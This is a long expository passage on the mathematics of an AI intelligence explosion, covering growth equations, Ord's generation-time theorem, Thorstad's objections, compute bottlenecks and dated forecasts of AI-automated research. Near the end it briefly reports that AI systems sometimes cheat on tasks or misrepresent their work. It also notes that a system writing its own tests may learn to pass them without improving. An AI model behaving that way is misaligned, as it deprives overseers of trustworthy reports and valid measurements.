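For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the exponent is 1.2. When efficiency doubles, the extra researchers raise the percentage growth rate by 52%, while the greater difficulty of the remaining ideas lowers it by 24%. Together, these effects raise the growth rate by 15%. If the two values are swapped, the exponent is 0.8 and each doubling of efficiency lowers the growth rate by 13%. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether β is too large in practice for singular growth.

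Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use *r* for the returns to research rather than for this exponent. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* defines returns of 1 as efficiency doubling when research input doubles, and returns of 2 as efficiency quadrupling. In Jones's notation, this quantity is λ/β. It exceeds 1 under the same condition as the exponent, so either one can be used to tell whether growth accelerates, but their values differ. When λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, Eth and Davidson's *r* is 1.5 and the exponent is 1.2.

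The crowding parameter may not suit AI well. In an afterthought to his paper, Solomonoff argued that human scientists can exchange only what they can put into words, whereas the parts of one large machine could share everything in full. He expected that a machine with *n* times the processing power would be much more than *n* times as productive. That corresponds to a λ greater than 1, which Jones's theory excludes.

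Ord points out that a model of this kind describes an explosion in the amount of research labour, not in intelligence, because *A* measures efficiency and each artificial researcher remains as intelligent as before. He regards the result as something of a lower bound, because the systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. The simple derivation also assumes that AI does all the research. Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, combine human and AI labour and let AI do a larger share as it becomes more efficient.

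### Super-exponential growth without a singularity

Under the power law, growth faster than exponential is always singular, but Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the equation. He replaces *kA*^*r* with an unspecified function *f*(*A*), the rate of progress at capability level *A*. Growth is super-exponential, meaning that it eventually overtakes every exponential, if *f*(*A*)/*A* rises without limit. A small gain d*A* takes a time of d*A*/*f*(*A*), and growth is singular if the sum of these times over all levels up to infinity is finite.

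Some functions pass the first test but fail the second. The simplest is *A* log *A*, for which the total time is infinite. Capability then grows as a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent grows exponentially. Moravec had found almost the same function, *A*(1 + log *A*), in 2003. With his function, if *A* starts at 1, it reaches 5.6 after one year and about 10^64 after five, but it is finite at every date. Squaring the factor in brackets makes *A* infinite after one year.

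According to Ord, Kurzweil considered *A* log *A* more plausible than *A* raised to any power above 1, because he did not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Kurzweil, the writer most closely associated with the Singularity, therefore did not expect a singularity in the mathematical sense. *A* log *A* growth could arise if each AI researcher's contribution grew with the logarithm of the total number of researchers, for instance because they learn a little from one another. Ord accepts that the range of such functions is narrow, and that a little crowding or a slight rise in the difficulty of finding ideas would push growth out of it. If progress were continuous, this type of growth would matter little.

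### Generation time

Progress in AI comes in steps, however, because an improvement has no effect on later research until someone has built the improved system. Ord compares this to the howl of feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel between them. People hardly notice steps that short, so a continuous equation describes the rise well enough. In AI research, a step may take months or years.

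Suppose capability starts at 1 and the yearly gain equals its square. If the gain feeds back continuously, capability becomes infinite after one year. If it feeds back once a year, capability goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. This growth is still super-exponential, but capability stays finite at every date, however fast the gains increase, because only finitely many steps come before any date and each adds a finite amount.

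Ord calls the time it takes to go once round the loop, from one AI system to the better one it helps to make, the generation time. He borrows the term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. His main theorem is that growth in steps is singular if and only if it meets two conditions:

- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- The gains in capability add up to infinity.

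He names the first the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time. The proof has three cases. If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many generations come before any given date, and their total gain is finite. If the gains have a finite total, capability stays below some limit even after infinitely many generations. If both conditions hold, infinitely many generations finish by a certain date, and capability passes every finite level.

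A singularity requires generation times that add up to a finite total and capability gains that add up to infinity. Generation times of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ years and so on add up to two years, so a fixed gain in capability per generation is enough. The gains can even shrink, as in 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, because these still add up to infinity. But generation times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ years and so on shrink too slowly to have a finite total, so they cannot produce a singularity, however much capability grows per generation.

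According to Ord, Moravec had come close to this result when he worked out how much faster each generation of computers would have to be. Solomonoff's repeated doubling is more than enough to fit infinitely many generations into a finite time. If the first step takes two years and the *n*th generation of machines works *n*² times as fast as the first, infinitely many generations fit into about 3.3 years. If it works only *n* times as fast, a million generations take about 29 years, and the total time grows without limit as more are added. Eth and Davidson considered a similar process in which AI systems repeatedly shorten the time needed to train their successors, though they did not suggest that this could go on for ever.

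Generation time is different from doubling time, which forecasters quote more often. In the example with yearly steps, capability doubles once in the first year and almost 11 times in the fifth, so the doubling time falls towards zero. Each generation still takes a year, however, and the growth is not singular. A shrinking doubling time therefore shows that growth is faster than exponential, but not that it will become infinite in a finite time.

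Singular growth may also be slow for a very long time. Ord compares two processes to show how sharp the boundary is between singular and non-singular growth. Working them out in years shows how little that boundary may matter in practice, since the non-singular process grows far faster over the first few decades. In that process, the *n*th generation takes 1/*n* years and multiplies capability *A* by 2^*A*. In the singular one, the *n*th generation takes 1/*n*^1.01 years and adds only 1/*n* to capability. Both start at 1. After four generations, or a little over two years, capability in the non-singular process is a number with 620 digits. The singular process reaches infinite capability after about 101 years, but in year 50 its capability is only about 70.

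### The phases of an explosion

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall to zero. AI can improve AI through loops of very different lengths. Developing a successor to the lithography machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades, and designing a better training process takes months. An AI agent can redesign its scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and plan its work, in seconds. But improving the scaffold alone would probably soon stop yielding gains, and the longer loops include steps that take some minimum amount of time.

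If no generation can take less than three months, computer speed in Solomonoff's example still grows extremely fast, but it grows exponentially instead of reaching infinity at the end of year 4. The first four doublings still take 2, 1, ½ and ¼ years, a total of three years and nine months. The fifth would have taken six and a half weeks but now takes three months, so it finishes at the end of year 4, when computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. After that, speed doubles four times a year, which multiplies it by 16 every year. By the end of year 6, computers are 8,192 times as fast as at the start.

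Ord expects a real explosion to follow roughly this course. At first, human research produces exponential growth at its usual rate. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall and the growth rate climbs, making growth super-exponential. Once generation times approach their minimum, growth becomes exponential again, now at machine speed. Eventually capability approaches a ceiling and growth slows. This assumes that each generation improves capability by a constant factor. If each one added only a constant amount, growth would become linear once generation times reached their minimum.

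An intelligence explosion could stop far below the highest possible intelligence. Silicon chips may stop improving long before computing reaches its physical limits, and the best possible neural network may be much worse than some undiscovered design. Training data may lack what a system needs to learn certain skills, particularly skills that people cannot put into words. The first system in the series may also have weaknesses that stop the process early. In the version of Solomonoff's example with a three-month minimum, a limit of 30 further doublings, about a billionfold improvement, would end the growth soon after year 10 even if nothing slowed it earlier. Ord sees no guarantee that an explosion would continue until the machine reasoned perfectly, as discussions of superintelligence sometimes assume, or that every explosion would end at the same level.

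In his view, the process could be dangerous even without a singularity. If AI merely made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring as much progress as humans alone would make in a decade. People would have a tenth of the time to study one generation of systems before the next arrived.

### The choice of scale

Researchers also have to decide what *A* measures, because intelligence has no agreed unit. Ord illustrates the problem with chess programs, which have improved at a roughly steady pace on the Elo scale, the usual rating system. But Elo is a logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, based on the odds of one player beating another, and on that measure the programs have improved exponentially. Both descriptions are correct, and growth can similarly be super-exponential on one scale but only exponential on its logarithm.

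Choosing between a measure and its logarithm cannot create or remove a singularity. If a quantity rises without limit before a certain date, so does its logarithm, and Ord shows that the same holds for any two measures that must go to infinity together.

However, a measure with no upper limit can correspond to one that stops at 100%, as in Hutter's example of perfect chess. Ord's example is the average time a machine works before it makes a mistake. If the machine's reliability rises to 100%, this time becomes infinite, although nothing else about the machine does. Physicists would call this a coordinate singularity, which disappears when they describe the same thing with different quantities. Early mathematical descriptions of black holes had one at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it was only a product of the coordinates.

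Ord thinks this applies to one of the most widely used measures of AI progress, the time horizon estimated by the testing organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with an infinite time horizon could do the kinds of computer work in METR's tests at any length without failing. But it might still learn poorly from experience or lack creativity, and another system might solve much harder problems with much less computing.

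The efficiency that Davidson and his colleagues model may have the same limitation. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. Even unlimited computing power might not make current systems good at work that a program can't check. The measured efficiency could then go to infinity while the systems remained worse than people at some kinds of thinking.

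### What a limited record can show

Measurements over a limited period cannot show whether growth is singular, because that depends on the whole path to infinity. Ord gives the example of a measure of intelligence that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. A forecaster relying on the power law would conclude that it was heading for infinity. But if the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure reaches about 310 times its starting value after a year and never becomes infinite.

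Early measurements can mislead in either direction because the exponent can change. Suppose capability follows the power law with an exponent of 0.8 for five years, and a discovery then raises the exponent to 1.2 without a sudden jump in the rate of progress. Measurements during the first five years would correctly show diminishing returns, yet capability would become infinite in year 15. If the exponent instead began at 1.2 and later fell to 0.8, early measurements would wrongly suggest that a singularity was coming.

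Ord still counts an exponent above 1 over some range as weak evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as weak evidence against it. Measurements of AI capability are also rough, and when the exponent is close to 1, a small error can reverse the forecast. An estimate of 1.02, give or take 0.05, would be compatible with growth reaching infinity within 15 years or never reaching it.

He therefore recommends looking at the returns, how they are changing, and how far and how fast generation times can fall. Governments could require the leading AI companies to report their current generation times, particularly for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, and for later reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The speed-ups companies have measured so far are mostly in the pace of research, and faster research does not necessarily bring the next generation of models sooner.

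## Reasons to doubt runaway growth, and the replies

The growth equations show what an intelligence explosion would require. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) gives five reasons to doubt that AI could meet those requirements for long. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. But he disputes that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude above ours.

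### The burden of proof

Thorstad considers this claim extraordinary, so he gives it a low prior probability and asks for strong evidence. In one model from *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Ordinary exponential growth is far slower. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, and 20 years even with doubling every two years. Accelerating growth also tends to end. A well-known 1960 model extrapolated world population growth to infinity by 2026, but in 2019 the United Nations expected the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

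Stronger claims about runaway growth need more evidence. Bostrom thought a takeoff lasting between minutes and years was highly likely, while Chalmers defends only the claim that superintelligence will arrive within centuries, absent defeaters. Thorstad's demand for evidence is therefore fair against Bostrom's timetable but much weaker against Chalmers's. In his 2012 reply to critics, Chalmers added that even a 1% chance of a Singularity in the next century would justify having a hundred people think hard about it, which is a reason to study the subject but not to believe the conclusion.

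### Ideas become harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. His main example comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who calculated that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept to Moore's law only because the industry increased its research effort eighteen-fold, or about 7% a year. Thorstad argues that artificial researchers would face the same decline, because the problems themselves get harder, whoever works on them.

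Defenders of the intelligence explosion accept nearly all of this. Their models already include diminishing returns, as the parameter β in Jones's equation, and the outcome depends on whether better AI adds research labour faster than the problems get harder. Bloom's figures show how it might. If chip density doubled every two years, it doubled between 21 and 22 times over that period, while research effort doubled just over four times. Each doubling therefore took only about 14% more effort than the one before. Chip companies had to hire people to supply that extra effort, but if every doubling in the efficiency of AI also doubled the amount of research AI could do, the supply of labour would rise by 100%, compared with the 14% that was enough for chips.

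This calculation assumes that AI does all the research and needs no other inputs. AI software may well also be harder to improve than chips. In the chip example, capacity doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that AI efficiency doubles only 1.07 times for each doubling of research effort, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Growth slows down if this figure is below 1. Other published central estimates run from about 0.8 to 4, and Eth and Davidson think the evidence suggests that feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

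Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express the threshold differently, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They find that a one-point gain on the index must raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15% for acceleration to sustain itself. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, though they think it has been rising. On that estimate, diminishing returns currently prevent self-sustaining acceleration, but one or two better measurements could change that conclusion.

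### Work that does not speed up

A process can go no faster than its slowest part allows. If machines eliminate nine hours of a ten-hour project, the last hour remains and the project is only ten times as fast. Thorstad, who takes this point from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, concludes that a single bottleneck that is hard to remove is enough to slow self-improvement.

One candidate for a bottleneck in AI research is the work that only people can do. Tadepalli objects that the usual growth models hide this problem because they treat enough weak researchers as a substitute for a strong one. They imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's own model separates the share of research tasks that AI can perform from its efficiency, meaning how much work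 it does on those tasks with a given computer. The remaining human tasks limit progress if the share stops growing. If efficiency stops growing instead, a fixed stock of computers has to cover more and more tasks.

The model also contains a reply to Thorstad. AI never has to take over the last task, as long as the human share of the work keeps shrinking quickly. On Tadepalli's central figures, that share shrinks by a factor of about 2.5 with each doubling of cumulative research. He gets this from METR's time horizons by assuming that an AI model can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. That is a strong assumption, because some short tasks may be hard for AI. Cunningham and colleagues mention a lack of research "taste" as a possible bottleneck, and a judgement of taste may take an expert five minutes.

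When Tadepalli varied his inputs across the published evidence, both conditions for an explosion held in 49% of the simulated cases. He warns against reading this as a probability. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of cases, and knowing its true rate of progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. The human bottleneck is therefore a weaker objection than it first appears, at least if time horizons measure the right thing. His model leaves out another bottleneck, the computing power researchers need for experiments.

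### Whether labour can replace computing power

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls the limited supply of computing power for experiments one of the strongest objections to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. Even with good ideas, millions of artificial researchers may have to wait for computers to test them.

Economists describe the problem with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Let *K* be the computing power available for experiments and *L* the research labour. If both matter equally, research effort is

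*F* = (½*K*^*ρ* + ½*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (σ − 1)/σ

At σ = 1 this becomes the square root of *KL*, and at σ = 0 it becomes the smaller of the two inputs. Suppose a laboratory starts with *K* and *L* both equal to 1, and AI then multiplies the labour while the computers stay the same. The table shows the resulting research effort.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1 million times | Upper limit |
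|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | about 320,000 | none |

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and other research inputs, is 0.5, multiplying labour by a million only doubles research effort. If σ is above 1, more labour always increases research effort, and by a great deal.

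Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the conditions for an explosion. In the earlier example, λ (the crowding parameter) is 0.6 and β is 0.4. If σ is above 1, an explosion follows because λ is larger than β. If σ is exactly 1, only labour's share of λ counts, and growth slows because that share, 0.3, is smaller than β. If σ is below 1, research effort hits a ceiling, and an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as research went on. If they did, human researchers could have set one off without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. When σ is 1, the outcome also depends on computing's share. According to a summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a share of about two-thirds cuts the returns to research roughly threefold, to below 1.

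To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over those years, so they could check how strongly companies shifted towards it. Their first model compares staff with raw computing power and gives a σ of 2.58, which means companies can easily substitute one for the other. The second instead uses the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest AI models. As those AI models grow, each experiment needs more computing power. This version gives a σ of −0.10. The theory does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

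The same 27 observations support opposite conclusions, and the data are weak. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing at most of these companies, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. They admit that, for the second model, this nearly amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. The first model's result is also fragile, since σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold, when they calculated the price of computing another way.

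The best reply to the compute bottleneck is that good researchers need fewer large experiments, because they choose them more carefully or run small ones and extrapolate. If a test at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-sized one, the same computers can run a thousand times as many. But a one-off gain like this does not change Whitfill and Wu's conditions. Artificial researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating as models grew. Nobody has measured whether they can, and until someone does, the compute bottleneck remains the most serious objection to an explosion on existing hardware.

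### Physical limits

Chips are hard to keep improving because they get hot and new factories cost billions of dollars. Thorstad points out that the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, which is why most forecasters expected Moore's law to end in the 2020s if it had not ended already. He expects any other path to better AI to eventually run into the laws of physics or a shortage of resources.

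The time experiments take also limits growth. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that a more intelligent scientist picks better experiments but cannot make each one finish sooner. A cell culture, for example, still needs time to grow. This limit has a similar effect to the minimum generation time in Ord's model, though it is much looser in digital work, where a test may take seconds.

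Software can improve without new factories, though, and *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) treats software progress as a separate feedback loop. Chalmers argued in 2012 that even if human intelligence were already close to the best possible, faster machines in larger numbers would come close to superintelligence. He imagined a being that achieved in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. The example is somewhat weak, because much of that project consisted of building reactors and enriching uranium, and a mind that finished the calculations in a second would still have had to wait years for the plutonium.

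Physical limits guarantee that growth ends somewhere. They are a poor argument against superintelligence, however, unless they lie close to the human level.

### Exponential inputs, linear results

Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the inputs that produce it. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. In all five, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved linearly at best. The number of transistors on the best chips increased by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

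Thorstad suggests a definition of intelligence from the AI researcher François Chollet, who defines it as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and has experienced. By that definition, running the same learning program on a faster chip may not make a system more intelligent.

Some of the straight lines come from the choice of scale, as in Ord's example of chess ratings. Thorstad challenged his opponents to find a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially, and METR's time horizon has since become a candidate. According to Tadepalli, it has doubled every four to seven months, with less than half of that growth coming from better algorithms and the rest from more computing power.

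The useful measure for the feedback loop is how much research a system gets done. Based on the chip figures, each doubling of capacity has to raise research output by about 14% to keep up with the growing difficulty. Output can therefore grow much more slowly than capacity without ending the acceleration. But the percentage gain shrinks if each doubling adds the same fixed amount of research. If that amount equals the initial output, for example, the first doubling raises output by 100%, but after about seven doublings the gain is less than 14%. Thorstad's objection succeeds if research output grows in a way like this, and his game and weather data are not enough to show whether it does.

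### The cases made by Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis mainly by comparing Turing with an average person. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, so it provides little evidence about whether returns hold up over many generations. He also accuses Chalmers of conflating intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but far worse at designing computers.

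In 2012 Chalmers had answered a related objection from the AI researcher Drew McDermott, that a series of ever smaller improvements can approach a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument defines each step as having at least a certain size, so the steps cannot shrink toward zero. The logic of the argument therefore holds, and the dispute is over the premise that machines can keep taking steps that large. Chalmers acknowledged this, saying that the prospects for a Singularity might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators had focused on it.

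Chalmers also reports a parody suggested by a teacher in one of his audiences. It defines a superteacher as someone trained to teach better than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects one, presumably because a teacher who is 10% better does not produce pupils who teach 10% better, and because human brains can absorb only so much. Chalmers thinks AI design may differ on both points. The parody still shows that an argument of the form Good used proves nothing without evidence about how much a better designer improves the next design.

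In Bostrom's argument, intelligence rises at a rate equal to the design effort applied, which he calls optimization power, divided by the resistance to improvement, which he calls recalcitrance. Thorstad finds most of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low resistance either modest or speculative. An AI could learn from the entire Library of Congress, for instance, but humanity already has that library. Bostrom also assumed that constant effort had doubled the capacity of computer systems every 18 months, which implies that resistance is inversely proportional to capacity, *I*. Once the system does its own design work, effort also grows with *I*. Under these assumptions, the rate of improvement is proportional to *I*², and capacity reaches infinity at a finite date.

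Thorstad points out that effort grew eighteen-fold rather than staying constant. He concludes that resistance has risen and that Bostrom's model would not produce even exponential growth. This goes too far, because Bostrom measures resistance per unit of improvement, while the eighteen-fold figure is the effort per doubling. On a two-year schedule, a doubling in 2014 added about three million times as many transistors as one in 1971, so the effort per added transistor fell enormously. If we correct for the growth in effort and assume no loss from crowding, the rate becomes proportional to about *I*^1.8 instead of *I*², and intelligence still reaches infinity in finite time. Thorstad's other criticism of Bostrom, that intelligence does not keep pace with hardware, is stronger.

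### Models trained on their own output

A newer objection concerns how language models learn. A company could have a model write the training data for its successor and repeat the process indefinitely. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) shows that this process does not tend to improve the models. If the successor is trained only to match the old model's output, the best possible successor is an exact copy.

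In practice the copies get worse, because each generation is trained on only a finite sample and rare outputs drop out by chance. In a simple model with *N* samples per generation, each generation loses on average a fraction 1/*N* of its diversity. With 100 samples, half the diversity is gone after 69 generations. Eventually a single output remains. This model describes pure resampling, but real training is more complicated.

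Outside information can prevent the decline, and a little may be enough. Suppose real data make up half of the first update, a third of the second, a quarter of the third and so on. Although the share shrinks towards zero, only a hundredth of the original error remains after 99 updates. If the shares are instead a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, their total influence is too small, and half of the original error never goes away.

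The correction can come from sources other than human text. A chess program can generate all its own games because the rules determine who won. A proof checker can reject an invalid proof independently of the model that wrote it, and a computer can run a proposed program and time it. Zenil and colleagues accept that all of these avoid the problem, and they describe some recent frontier systems as no longer purely statistical language models. Their objection therefore applies to a closed loop that the leading companies do not rely on.

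A harder problem is that broad self-improvement would also require better tests, and a system that writes its own tests may learn to pass them without becoming more capable. AI research is less exposed to this problem than most fields, since engineers can train a new design and measure how well it works. But those experiments need computing power, so relying on them makes the previous bottleneck more important.

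### One project or the whole economy

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson disagree about where such growth would happen. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 (quoted in Luuk) that past a critical point "self-improvement reaches superintelligence on a timescale of weeks or less". Growth that fast would happen inside one project, before the rest of the world could catch up. Bostrom likewise thought a rapid takeoff would probably leave a single project dominant.

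In his comment on Chalmers's paper, Hanson argued that its conclusion was too weak to be significant, because rising IQ scores and cultural development across society would produce vastly greater intelligence anyway. Chalmers replied that Hanson had ignored the timescale. IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade. At that rate they would rise 90 points in 300 years, far less than the gap between a mouse and a human. Chalmers also saw little reason to think that culture and the economy would close the gap within centuries.

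This dispute depends partly on whether research labour can replace computing power. If it can, one company with a good enough model could pull far ahead using the machines it already owns, much as Yudkowsky feared. If it cannot (a low σ), the company needs more chips and electricity, and so depends on suppliers, investors and customers. That would favour Hanson's view, but growth could still accelerate over a longer period. Cunningham and colleagues include this slower loop in their analysis, in which AI raises economic output and the output pays for more computing.

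### An explosion that stops early

Some of these objections imply that an explosion would never begin, and others only that it would end. If ideas get harder to find faster than AI adds labour, growth slows from the start. A physical limit has no effect until the process reaches it. Cunningham and colleagues stress that feedback strong enough to accelerate progress today may weaken later as some input runs short.

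The two-input example can produce such a case when σ is 0.9, λ is 0.6, β is 0.2, computing power is fixed, and artificial labour grows in step with the efficiency of AI. By Whitfill and Wu's conditions there is no explosion, because σ is below 1, but growth still accelerates until efficiency has risen 512-fold, and then slows. The acceleration is mild, with the percentage growth rate peaking only about 36% above its starting level. If σ were 2.58 and everything else were unchanged, the growth rate would never stop rising.

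## Dated forecasts and measurements of the feedback

People began putting dates on the Singularity decades before anyone could measure how much AI speeds up AI research. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century. He did not derive the date from a trend, and it was wrong. His guess about the method was better. He expected the machine to be a very large artificial neural network, like the leading AI systems of 2026.

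In 1993, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this forecast on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and he gave specific years because AI enthusiasts had already been making similar claims for thirty years. The forecast period has four years left.

Solomonoff's 1985 example also implies that hardware equivalent to 10,000 computer scientists would become affordable in 2025 and that his infinity point would follow in about 2036. Companies have since spent far more on AI than he assumed, but AI equivalent to 10,000 computer scientists was not available at any price in 2025.

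Kurzweil gave a much more detailed timetable in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He estimated that simulating a brain takes about 10^16 calculations per second. He extended the trend in the price of computing to predict that a supercomputer would reach that speed by 2010 and a $1,000 computer by around 2020. He expected brain scans to contribute to a working model of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, and a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029 by passing for a human in conversation. He set the Singularity at 2045, when he expected machine intelligence to be about a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

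The supercomputer Kurzweil forecast arrived about a year late, when Japan's K computer passed 10^16 calculations per second in 2011. The cheap computer did not arrive on time either. Nvidia's RTX 3080, a graphics card released in 2020 for about $700, performs about 3 × 10^13 calculations per second at standard precision, so a dollar bought less than 1/200 of the computing he had forecast. The less precise arithmetic that neural networks use narrows this gap but does not close it. Kurzweil may still be right about 2029, but partly for reasons he did not give, because researchers built today's AI mainly by training neural networks on text, without a model of the scanned brain.

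Kurzweil predicts human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045, sixteen years later. That gap is consistent with steady growth, but the intelligence explosion Good described should take much less time. If human-level AI arrived in 2029 and growth stayed steady until 2045, this would support Kurzweil's view and count against Good's.

### Forecasts since 2025

Recent forecasters mostly try to date particular stages on the way to superintelligence. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an intelligence explosion takes place in 2027. They later added a note that 2027 was their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of having happened, and it can fall well after the most likely year if the forecaster gives some probability to much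 later dates. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by one of the co-authors on Astral Codex Ten, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 when the scenario appeared. Other team members' medians were in the later 2020s or early 2030s.

In December 2025, Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, published the *AI Futures Model*, which put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. A major reason was that the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. In its update for the second quarter of 2026, the group moved its forecast dates slightly earlier.

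The group's first milestone is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company, if it had to choose, would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. An automated coder could exist while people still decided which experiments to run.

Two forecasts from people at AI companies concern a later stage. In *Import AI 455*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of AI research with no human involved at over 60% by the end of 2028 (Clark, 2026). He defined this as a system that could plausibly build its own successor autonomously. Lermen (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, predicted an automated research "intern" by late 2026 and a fully automated research system by 2028. Neither forecast gives a date for superintelligence, and an AI that could build its successor unaided might still take as long as people do.

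Both men also co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., September 2026), whose 22 authors include the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that, by some tentative extrapolations, AI will automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. They think people should take seriously even the possibility of full automation within the next few years.

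### What the companies report

Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how much of their research AI does. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025. The share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Both figures are the company's own, and it used its own models to rate the work for the second.

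The share of research work that AI does is different from how much it speeds up research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the other 74% at their old pace, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The figure for code is even harder to interpret, because programming is only part of research. Suppose engineers used to spend a third of their time writing code. If AI now writes 80% of it and takes up none of their time, they save about 27% of their hours and work about 1.4 times as fast. Time spent checking the AI's code would lower this estimate, and AI help with other tasks would raise it.

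OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building a research intern, which it defines as a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) writes in its summary of Chan and colleagues' paper that OpenAI's systems "routinely" complete such tasks. By OpenAI's own measurements, however, people had to intervene in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully.

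The evidence from individual experiments is similarly mixed. Chan and colleagues cite an automated pipeline that generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. In some situations, AI also predicts better than experts which research ideas will work. But GPT-6 failed some debugging tasks from OpenAI's own research that experienced staff can solve in hours or days. AI systems also sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done, so someone has to check their results.

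Other companies make vaguer claims. The personal blog post *2027*, by therandomarchivist, reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors on 28 October that AI was already speeding up the training and release of Google's models. It also says that in November OpenAI classified its GPT-6.2 Astra model as "High" in AI self-improvement. A personal blog is a weak source, and neither claim includes a figure for how much faster research has become.

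### METR's report on Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published an outside estimate of that speed, after four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. According to the summary in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), they found that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, judged by scores on well-specified tests, mainly because of AI itself.

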